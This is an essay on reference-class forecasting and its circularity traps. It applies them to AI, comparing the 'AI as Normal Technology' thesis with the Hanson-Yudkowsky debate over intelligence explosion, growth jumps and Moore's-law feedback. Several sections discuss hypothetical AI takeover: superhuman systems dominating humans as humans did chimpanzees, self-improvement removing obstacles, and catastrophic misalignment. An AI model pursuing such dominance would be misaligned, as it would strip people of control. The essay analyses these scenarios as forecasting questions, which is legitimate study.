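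The two findings may be compatible. The deals an investor remembers best could easily be the most successful ones, and returns vary so much that a single deal is a poor guide. Green and Armstrong's experts had to write down similarities and differences before rating a conflict, so they chose the closest case more carefully. Lovallo and his colleagues also tested similarity-based forecasting on film revenues. This method gives more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one, so forecasters don't have to draw a sharp line around the class. But someone has to judge the similarities, and a film executive who already expects a hit can rate earlier hits as the most similar. An article in McKinsey Quarterly reports that when executives do look at outside data, they have often already formed an impression.

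The order of the steps therefore matters. Green and Armstrong told experts to list analogies without considering how similar they were to the case being forecast. They also chose a rule for turning the list into a forecast before testing the rule's accuracy. Experts could still recall the cases that suited their opinions, but they could not drop a case after seeing what it implied.

### From projects to technologies

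None of these studies dealt with forecasting what a new technology would do. Kokotajlo interviewed a superforecaster who guessed that some questions about technology would be fairly easy, such as whether solar panels and computer hardware will keep getting cheaper, but that predicting when new technologies will appear would be very difficult. Work on the history of technology suggests why the two might differ.

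J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who study technological change, pooled the cost histories of 53 technologies in 2016. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. They then pretended to stand at many points in the past, extrapolated each technology's own trend, and compared the forecasts with later costs. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

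K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ under the root comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows in proportion to the time ahead. If K is 0.1 and m is 10, a typical error is a factor of about 1.3 after five years and about 2.2 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond also allowed shocks to carry over from one year to the next, which widens the errors. Once they had adjusted for the size of each technology's shocks and the length of the forecast, errors from very different technologies followed much the same distribution.

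Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of solar panels from solar panels' own rate of improvement, and use other technologies only to estimate how far such extrapolations tend to miss. A forecaster who wants solar power to look cheap therefore can't get a faster rate by comparing it with computer chips. But Farmer and Lafond needed technologies with long cost records and left out those without a statistically significant improvement, so their selection guaranteed that every technology in the class had become cheaper. Their results can help forecast a technology whose cost is already falling steadily, but they can't show how likely a new invention is to reach that point.

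AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked how often technological progress jumps suddenly. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. If a record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose by 200, the jump would be 100 years. The group examined just under forty trends and found ten events that amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure. One was the atomic bomb, which had vastly more explosive power per kilogram than any earlier weapon.

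Ten large jumps in about forty trends, or roughly one for every four, is probably too high a rate for technologies in general, because the researchers had looked for trends in which people suspected a jump. The rate also depends on whether it is counted per trend or per decade. If each trend covered a hundred years (an invented figure), the record would contain about 400 decades, with a 2.5% chance of a large jump in any one of them. The choice of measure matters too, since AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when the atomic bomb arrived.

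Someone who expects a new technology to improve steadily could cite the 53 cost histories, and someone who expects a sudden leap could cite the ten jumps, but both would be using a collection that favored their answer from the start. A fairer count would start with a list of trends compiled for another purpose, with the measure for each trend fixed before anyone looks at its shape.

### What people now call the outside view

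Two years after reviewing the tournament evidence, Kokotajlo complained that people were giving intuition the credit that reference classes had earned. He recommended dropping the phrase "outside view", which people used not only for reference classes but also for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias by an amount that felt right, and doubting a claim because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class. One person had told him that since nobody had ever seen artificial general intelligence take off, any attempt to understand it had to use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work far better if there had been many such events to count.

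Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that banning the phrase might not help, because he expected people to say "reference class forecasting" instead and keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted. In his view, the successful experiments had all involved predicting another case of the same kind as the earlier ones, such as how late someone will finish their Christmas shopping based on previous years. He proposed treating a comparison as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another.

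The curriculum team easily passes this test, since it was one more team doing the same kind of work. Yudkowsky's rule is harder to apply to a new technology. An RNA vaccine worked differently from every licensed vaccine but had to go through the same stages of human trials, so whether it belonged in their reference class depended on which differences a forecaster thought would affect the timing. The rule can expose a careless comparison, but people who disagree about which differences are relevant will apply it differently.

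Another commenter thought the difference Yudkowsky described was one of degree. Treating this year's Christmas shopping as the same kind of event as in past years is also a judgement, though an easy one, and a forecaster must still decide whether to count the last ten years or a whole adult life.

The longest reply defended the broad use of the phrase. Its author argued that most of the methods on Kokotajlo's list are still statistical reasoning. Someone who defers to experts is assuming that experts in that field are usually right. Extending a long trend for a few more years relies on how seldom such trends end abruptly. Even a dislike of weird claims can work this way. A person handed a flyer in the street about politicians hoarding a quantum cure for cancer can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because such flyers are nearly always wrong. (He conceded that mixing several methods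 by intuition didn't fit this description very well.)

He gave an example from AI. Some people had argued that AI systems matched insects at about the time computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain, so human-level systems should arrive once computers matched the human brain. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both credited much earlier machines with roughly the intelligence of insects, so he thought the newer argument belonged to a class of impressions that had proved unreliable. Someone else objected that Bostrom's remark, a single sentence in a 1998 paper, was probably a quip. The class had so few cases that removing this one could shrink it considerably.

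The defender has a point about the form of the reasoning, but the tournament results don't transfer to every argument of that form. The volunteers who forecast so well were answering questions that would resolve within months, and many had a record to consult. Nobody in the thread had counted flyers. "Weird claims are usually wrong" may well be true of them, but without a count, a forecaster could choose almost any probability below 50% and call it the outside view.

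The same commenter also offered a better argument for starting from base rates. Tournament forecasters could have placed any political question in many reference classes, with no clear principle for choosing among them, yet this apparently didn't ruin their forecasts. He took this as slight evidence that people can choose classes sensibly, but allowed that the problem might be far larger elsewhere. Those forecasters also saw their scores and could learn which kinds of comparison had misled them. Someone forecasting the effects of a new technology over several decades doesn't get that feedback in time to use it.

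## The case for classing AI with earlier technologies

We can't check a thirty-year forecast about AI for another thirty years, but we can already study how electricity changed the economy over that long a period. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton use such inventions as their guide. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and with people and organisations mostly keeping control.

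### What "normal" means

A normal technology in this sense can be enormously important. Narayanan and Kapoor give electricity and the internet as examples, and the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, adds the car when he summarises their view. All three are general-purpose technologies, meaning they spread through most of the economy and changed many kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" to reject the view that AI is "akin to a separate species". They call their scenario the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

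They don't think a normal technology is predictable, either. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses forecasts that Kokotajlo made in 2021. They write that his predictions about the technology itself were eerily accurate, but that he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded. They think social effects depend on how people respond to a technology, which nobody can work out from its technical abilities alone.

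To argue for a slow pace, they separate the invention of methods, the building of applications and adoption. They divide adoption into individuals learning to use a product and organisations changing around it. A language model can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A company has to turn the model into a product that finds relevant cases without inventing any. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and law firms and courts may have to change their rules. A better model does little to speed up these later stages.

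Electricity is the main precedent for the last stage. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, which summarises the essay, recounts that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station. Factories had to reorganise around electric power before they gained much from it. The comparison therefore depends on a similarity between the factory owners of 1900 and today's firms, rather than between the technologies themselves.

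Safety can slow the earlier stages too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because each round put cars on real roads.

A forecaster who accepts the class still has to choose cases within it. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good comparison but would give equal weight to two other episodes. The great productivity boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technologies, and the boom that computers produced in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who relies on electrification would expect a large gain from AI after a long wait, while one who relies on computers would also expect a long wait but only a brief gain.

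### Counting users and counting hours

A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of these ranges, the productivity gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that an hour of work with AI was about 25% more productive. If the same share of workers as of adults used it, the average user spent half an hour to three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it.

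The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison leaves out how many hours people used each technology and how much a PC cost. They think it "quite possible" that generative AI has spread much more slowly. In their guide, they raise similar objections to other popular figures.

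| Group | Broad count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2024 | 40% had used generative AI | AI took up 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours |
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | hundreds of millions had access | under 1% used its "thinking" models on a given day |
| American doctors, 2024 | a majority used AI | about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis |

The narrower counts are a better measure of how far AI has changed people's work. But they include only part of what the broader counts include, so they were bound to make adoption look slower. Showing that AI has spread more slowly than the PC would require knowing what share of work hours people spent on PCs when the technology was two or three years old. Without that figure the comparison remains unsettled, and the phrase "quite possible" roughly reflects that.

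Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about a widely shared chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. The chart compares ChatGPT with services that each had a special reason to start slowly. Social networks such as Instagram tend to be of little use until other people join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix required a subscription. The chart also stops at 100 million users, and ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

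Their critics have figures as well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and other authors of the AI 2027 scenario, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The two figures for doctors, 12% and 76%, differ by a factor of six, partly because the surveys asked about different uses. A forecaster could describe the medical profession as slow or fast to adopt AI without misquoting anyone. (All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they cover only the first years of chatbots.)

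### Parts of the category that anyone can check

Researchers can check some of the features that make AI "normal" without knowing what its effects will be. Surveys can show whether people use it for many kinds of work. Studies of firms can show whether their gains depend on retraining staff, redesigning procedures or waiting for a regulator. If AI shares these features with electricity, the time electricity took to spread is relevant evidence about how long AI will take.

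The label "general-purpose technology" can make evidence circular, because people usually apply it once an invention has already transformed the economy. The class therefore leaves out promising inventions that failed. It can't show that AI will matter as much as electricity did, though it can still help estimate how long a transformation takes once it has begun.

Two other parts of the idea of a normal technology, slow effects and human control, would build the forecast into the category. If a technology counts as normal because its effects arrived slowly, then normal technologies have slow effects by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor also view AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". If a technology must stay under control to count as normal, then the fact that every normal technology has stayed under control is no evidence about AI.

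In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that they sort technologies into normal and abnormal and class AI as normal. Their central claim is instead a causal one, that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many chances to influence the result. They consider this claim so modest that many readers find it "almost tautological".

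This is close to Manheim's view that a model should come before a reference class, and it is a fair answer to the charge that Narayanan and Kapoor picked electricity for its slow record. But the claim that AI's effects come from deployment is nearly a tautology, so it is consistent with both slow and fast change. It would still be true if every firm deployed AI next month. To forecast that change will take decades, Narayanan and Kapoor need the further claim that habits, institutions and safety requirements will keep limiting the pace however capable AI becomes. That claim could easily be false, and the historical record bears on it.

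### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the title phrase of their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The historical record can support each of these fairly or circularly.

Describing AI as a "normal technology," as Narayanan and Kapoor do, suggests comparing AI now with earlier technologies at the same age. Comparing hours of use is fair if the forecaster chooses that measure before seeing which technology comes out ahead. Switching from users to hours only because the number of AI users grew too fast to fit the category would be circular, even though hours may be the better measure. Narayanan and Kapoor have an independent reason for counting hours, since they argue that people benefit from a technology only after changing their habits. That reason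 would still apply if PCs had gained users faster than AI. But the history of earlier technologies can't show that present AI systems are tools under human control, because that depends on how those systems behave.

A fair argument for predicting that AI will be slow starts from features people can observe today. AI needs products, training and reorganisation, and earlier technologies that needed these took decades, so AI probably will too. The argument becomes circular if someone classes AI as normal because they expect it to be slow, then cites how slow normal technologies have been as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor don't use either argument to derive a probability of catastrophe from the record, and they argued in a 2024 essay on extinction probabilities that AI risk has no useful reference class.

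They also made testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response from 2026, claims that events are already refuting both. It cites evidence that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and were about 20% behind superforecasters, along with a study in which GPT-4 won most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. Neither result quite meets the terms of the prediction, because the median member of the public is not a trained forecaster and losing a debate does not harm the loser's interests. Still, because the category led to predictions that evidence could contradict, using it does more than restate its users' opinion.

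As a prescription, the phrase lets people learn from past policy without forecasting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen shocks, and warn that drastic measures to stop a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The reasoning becomes circular if someone drops that condition and argues both that AI is safe to treat as a tool because it is normal and that it is normal because we ought to treat it as a tool.

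A prescription can also help make the prediction come true. If governments follow this advice and AI spreads slowly under human control, nobody will know whether it would have done so without the advice. The guide accepts a version of this point, calling the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction" and allowing that people could choose very different futures.

Alexander and his co-authors also object to the essay calling catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an AI system that pursues the wrong goals) a "speculative" risk. They cite a column of 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" doubted the worst scenarios because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right. Alexander and his co-authors admit that this is one favourable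 example, and mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. A single case picked with hindsight can't show how often base-raters are wrong. But their narrower point is that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as though it were zero, and that holds however often base-raters are wrong.

### A machine that substitutes for thought

Electricity may be the wrong comparison even if AI spreads just as slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that every earlier technology complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates it. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* adds that people turned to brain work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what will be left for them if machines take over brain work as well. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan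 and Kapoor expect AI to replace people in much of what they do, even over several decades.

AI Futures Project also disputes the pace of adoption. It argues that a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal, without a committee having to buy and install anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander and his co-authors regard them as relics of the 2010s that reflect the most cautious users, and expect the boldest users to set the pace. They think the most important adopters are governments, armies and the AI companies themselves. They expect the companies to use AI repeatedly to improve AI, until it is capable enough to remove the remaining obstacles.

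Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most obstacles lie outside the technology, so a cleverer system doesn't remove them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the obvious drawbacks. Radiology is a closer test because reading scans is mental work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists outperform AI at any identified task. However, he chose radiology because a famous prediction about it had failed, so the example shows that a job can survive competition from AI but not how often jobs do. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, especially if AI comes to improve itself.

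Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's replies is weaker. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that this is true almost by definition, because any improvement in AI also improves the team. People once thought teams of a human and a computer could beat the best chess computers, but the paper says the human became useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but say that few real tasks resemble it. How many tasks do is a better question than whether intelligence has a coherent definition, because people can investigate it.

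Under Salmon's rule, a property should divide a class only if it changes the base rate. No earlier technology substituted for thought as broadly as AI might, so there is no historical evidence on whether this property changes the base rate, and the critics have to argue from causes. Their own comparisons are also open to circularity. The 2026 response places AI among technologies that "change what the species is", a class defined by its outcome. It also treats smartphones, search engines and social media as better comparisons for AI, but its only reason is that they took off in years instead of decades. A better reason would be that chatbots, like search engines, reached people through devices they already owned. The guide grants that this kind of instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

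Railways, steam power and computers all raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, according to an article published by the IMF (2025), which advises caution about extreme predictions. The 2026 response objects that this reasoning, taken to its limit, would rule out any change bigger than those already seen, but forecasters don't have to take it that far. A long run of failed predictions should lower their confidence in the next one without reducing it to zero.

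### How harmful the earlier technologies were

Someone can class AI with earlier technologies and still find little comfort in the comparison. In *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Diane Coyle warns that new technologies rarely raise living standards immediately and often cause profound disruption. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 20 May 2026, goes further, listing five transformations that may each have harmed most of the people first affected. Early writing, for example, mainly served palaces, temples and tax collectors.

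Readers of the post disagreed about how many of the transformations were harmful. One accepted farming and writing as harmful but doubted the case against iron. This reader also asked how many of the harms of coal-powered industry were new, since large cities had been deadly and child labour common long before, and thought that electricity and telephones had mostly helped the people they reached. Counting only farming and writing lowers the share of harmful transformations from 100% to 40%. The author conceded that electrification was arguable but insisted that the damage in early industrial areas was well documented. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor because they take the pace of change from electricity, the mildest of these cases, and use the Industrial Revolution as their analogy for the future of work.

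The count also depends on how one defines harm. Another reader suggested that well-off people in the year 1000 outnumbered everyone alive in 10,000 BC, so farming may have increased the total amount of good living while making the average life worse. The author replied that this was little comfort to anyone now facing a worse life.

Early results may not help settle the matter. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, with the worst harms arriving later. If harmful and harmless technologies both start well, a good start has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the author gives little weight to AI's benefits so far. Supposing that superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, the author gives 2:1 odds that people will widely agree there was a period when AI did more harm than good.

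None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. The post's author acknowledges this, agreeing with their description of AI and disputing only the predictions they draw from it. The objection is stronger against readers who take "normal" to mean "safe".

A more hopeful commenter suggested that modern institutions might handle AI as well as Norway handled its oil, while oil harmed poorer and less stable countries. The author thought Norway avoided this harm mainly because oil was a smaller part of its economy, but agreed that institutions matter and that regulation had stopped the worst abuses of industrialisation. However, if modern institutions can change how much harm a technology does, they may also change how fast it spreads, which would make the forty years that factories took to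 benefit from electricity a poorer guide to AI.

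## The case for a different class, or for causal reasoning instead

People who reject the comparison between AI and electricity often combine two claims. One is that AI belongs in a different class, such as newly dominant species or other capable agents. The other is that forecasts about AI should be based mainly on what makes it improve and act as it does, not on any class. It is hard to hold both, because someone who argues that AI may displace humans because humans displaced other animals is relying on a precedent. If they then reject the electricity comparison on the grounds that AI has no precedent, they have to reject the animal comparison too.

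### Is technology one kind of thing?

People who argue for a new class usually start by criticizing the old one. Controlled fire, ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses are all technologies, but they have little in common except that people made them by applying knowledge. Some people who worry about AI say that asking whether "technology" is good is a bucket error, meaning that it treats several separate things as one. They add that optimists make technology's record look good by leaving out harmful examples. Nuclear and chemical weapons are technologies too, but people who say that fears of new technology always prove foolish tend to classify them as "weapons" instead.

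This is a sound criticism of the broad class. Salmon would have said that the class isn't homogeneous, because a property anyone can check in advance, such as whether the makers intended to hurt people, divides it into parts with very different rates of harm. But the criticism doesn't show which narrower class to use. AI could belong with weapons or with "alien minds", which has no known members.

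Defenders of the broad class reply that "technology is usually good" can serve as a default that strong evidence can override, like "lying is usually wrong". They also point out that nobody has a superintelligent system to examine, so anyone who puts one in a narrow class is assuming it has the properties that define that class. That is true, but a forecaster who uses the broad class assumes those properties would make no difference.

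### What humans did to other animals

The argument from species starts with how humans came to dominate despite being far weaker than lions and, for their weight, weaker than chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and built on much the same plan, yet the fate of chimpanzees now depends largely on what people do with forests. This happened without people needing to hate chimpanzees. If AI systems became as much more capable than humans as humans are than chimpanzees, the argument goes, human survival would depend on what those systems did. Larsen had this comparison in mind when he likened AI to a new and smarter species.

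"Newly dominant species" is a class defined by its outcome, so it can't show how likely AI is to dominate. The class and its counts of extinctions can only help show what happens to everyone else once a newcomer dominates. A class chosen without looking at the outcome, such as "animals much cleverer than their neighbours", would include elephants, dolphins and crows, none of which became dominant.

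A better version looks for the features that set humans apart and checks whether AI has them. Yudkowsky suggested two in a late 2008 blog debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One is generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure. People can build both. The other is accumulation. A cat's knowledge dies with it, while people pass theirs on. Researchers can test AI systems for both features without making any forecast. If the systems have them, comparing AI to humans is no more circular than grouping John Smith with other cancer patients.

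The comparison would still rest on one case, and nobody can tell from humans alone whether generality and accumulation are enough for dominance or whether hands and a drive to spread were also necessary. Evolution gave humans that drive, whereas developers train AI systems for their own purposes, with varying success. Yudkowsky himself holds that whether a very powerful AI turned out well or badly would depend on its goals, and the history of chimpanzees contains no information about what those goals would be.

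Hanson looked instead at how easily others can copy a newcomer's advantage. Life as it now exists on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival, and chimpanzees could not copy the human brain. The first groups to adopt farming or industry also gained an advantage, but others learned their methods, so success varied much less between competitors. Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect this variation, including how fast information leaks, whether quality depends on a few big choices, and whether one win makes the next easier. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added several more.

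This is a fairer way to choose between the species class and the technology class, because two people who expected opposite outcomes had accepted the same list. They then disagreed about the facts. Yudkowsky argued that AI programs with different designs couldn't exchange what they had learned, so each program's improvements would stay with it. He was describing the software of 2008. Companies now publish trained models that other developers download and adapt, so on this point AI looks more like farming than like the human brain.

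### Hanson's growth jumps

The debate was mainly about whether one AI program could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

Hanson had no objection to dramatic forecasts. His reference class was a short list of moments when growth suddenly sped up.

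| Growth mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains, from 550 million BC | brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters, from 2 million BC | population | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming, from 4700 BC | population | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry, from about 1730 | the economy | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 15 times at first, now about 57 |

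If the next jump makes growth 57 to 270 times faster, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. If growth speeds up only 15 times, as it initially did with industry, the economy will double about once a year. Hanson himself estimated a doubling time of a week to a month. He expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, as they had with farming and industry, instead of going to a single machine.

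The series contains only three speed-ups, and it combines growth in brain sizes, populations and economies. Hanson defended it by pointing to where the idea of a growth mode came from. Anyone can invent a concept that makes sense of a distant future, he argued, so a new concept should first be tested on nearby cases, where people know enough to catch its mistakes. If a physicist proposed a new kind of matter to explain voids in the distant universe, colleagues would want to find or make some nearby before believing in it. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics on other questions, while Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few other people had used.

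This requirement offers some protection against circular evidence, because economists who developed a concept to explain factories can't have shaped it to support an opinion about AI. But the forecaster still chooses which tested concept to apply, and Yudkowsky thought most of the argument lay in that choice. He wrote that once Hanson had used the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, Hanson had very nearly finished his argument. Hanson replied that people can only understand new things through concepts collected from old ones, and that his concepts were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events".

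Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. Hanson's rule lowers the risk of believing a bad new idea, but following it sometimes means missing a real novelty.

### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky's main answer was that cases with different causes don't share a base rate. Hemlock killed other people who drank it, so we can predict that it would kill Socrates. We can also predict this by knowing that a chemical in hemlock blocks the signals from nerves to muscles, and that Socrates has ordinary nerves and muscles. The second method can work even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock.

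In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky argued that the outside view works when roughly the same causes operate each time, as when someone draws another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from it. His example is a student who planned to finish her last three essays nine or ten days early but finished them one or two days early. She will probably finish the next one about a day early too, even if she says this time is different. He denied that the success of such forecasts gives any authority to a forecast about self-improving AI based on the invention of farming.

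Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". A LessWrong writer called taw had classed belief in a coming AI transformation with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of 0%. Hanson's class implied an economy doubling within weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of deliberate human design, both of which would have proved wrong anyone who expected things to continue as before. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled the class that turned out right.

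Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) has a similar dispute. Plato argues that life follows death as waking follows sleep, so souls must survive. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Plato finds it self-evident that life is cyclical, and neither can settle the matter by comparing resemblances. The opponent suggests that people who argue about internal causes can at least test their claims.

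Hanson objected in the comments on the 2010 essay that he had never tried to end the argument, and that his case had always included much more than one extrapolation. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum based on how well tested their concepts are. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end the argument, but said he had tried to in the quoted post.

The barrel test is useful, but it proves less than Yudkowsky wanted. It shows that Hanson's class is weak evidence compared with a student's record of late essays, but not that a causal forecast is any stronger than Hanson's class. Plato makes this point in the dialogue when he suggests that a poor outside view might still beat the best available inside view.

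### When the engineers speed up

Yudkowsky made his most careful case for reasoning from causes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, economists had observed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. When the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit this pattern by tolerating more inflation, workers and employers came to expect it, and the pattern shifted because it had depended on the old policy. Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effects of a new policy should start from things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the technology and resources available to them.

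Yudkowsky applied causal reasoning to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. Extrapolating the trend assumes that progress depends only on time, but it comes from engineers' thinking. If AI researchers running on the chips replaced human engineers and thought a million times faster, he saw no reason why the next generation of chips should still take 18 months.

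Yudkowsky's other example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time they pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. A forecaster using the earlier pulls as a reference class would have predicted that the count would level off again. Fermi knew that each neutron would now lead, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron (1.0006), and that the count keeps growing whenever this average is above one. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he claimed only to make rough predictions about direction.

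### Choosing the premises

A forecaster can also pick a cause to suit an opinion. In the simplest version of the Moore's law argument, computer speed doubles every 18 months while humans do the research. If the researchers then run on the computers, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9 because they now think twice as fast, and the third takes 4.5. These times add up to a limit of 36 months, when speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky didn't believe that would happen, since physical limits would intervene, but he thought progress would accelerate.

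The calculation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each needs g times as much as the one before. After n doublings, the next one takes

18 × (g/2)ⁿ months

| g (invented values) | First four doublings, in months | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | infinite speed within 36 months |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | infinite speed within 72 months |
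| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | steady growth |
| 2.5 | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | ever slower growth |

History constrains g, which a forecaster could otherwise assume to be 1 to predict an explosion or 2.5 to predict none, much as one can adjust a class weight to recover a prior. Human researchers didn't get faster, so for chips to keep doubling on schedule, total research effort had to grow by a factor of g with each doubling. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people. Yudkowsky noted that Intel's spending and research hours had grown exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips, which puts g below 2.

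That evidence counts against the last two rows, at least for the years it covers. It doesn't show that g will stay below 2, and the model leaves out every step that faster thinking can't speed up. If each new generation of chips also needs a year of factory building, doublings can't happen more than once a year. A forecaster who leaves out the factories, or assumes that a clever AI would find a way to do without them, is again choosing a premise that no record constrains.

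Hanson made a similar complaint about growth models. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all predict either a modest loss or enormous profits. It tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of the enormous profits makes the investment a bargain. But very few million-dollar investments have returned billions, however many models predict that they could. Yudkowsky answered that some companies do grow like that. Hanson agreed, and said his point was only that finding a model that predicts explosive growth "says little about if it will actually happen". If a modeller can always find such a model, finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

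Yudkowsky could make the same charge in return. Hanson had used standard growth theory to model an economy with machine workers, but the model left out the possibility of minds faster than human ones. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it stopped counting as tested, and whether Hanson applied that limit equally to models whose conclusions he disliked. Hanson answered that standard models use a single quantity for labour, which already combines the number of workers with their speed. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people can't do what the original group could do in a hundred times as many years.

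A sceptic can use the track record of causal reasoning as a reference class. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives examples to support its author's impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. The author wanted to draw attention to the negative side of the record, so the examples aren't a fair sample, and one man's errors can't discredit a method that engineers use every day. But engineers who predict how a new bridge will behave have tested its materials many times. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error.

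### An exemption that nothing could refute

In 2026, a critic of arguments about AI catastrophe objected that nothing can refute their main premise, that AI is different. When someone points out that earlier technologies ran into bottlenecks, believers reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round them. They dismiss evidence about present AI because their claim concerns superintelligence. And since nobody has specified what a superintelligence would be like, they can suppose that it differs from any precedent in whatever way the argument requires. The critic thought this helped explain how people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or 50%.

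If the charge is right, no evidence can support the claim either, which believers may not realise. A claim that fits every possible observation equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 for all of them, so neither rapid nor slow progress in AI can support or refute it.

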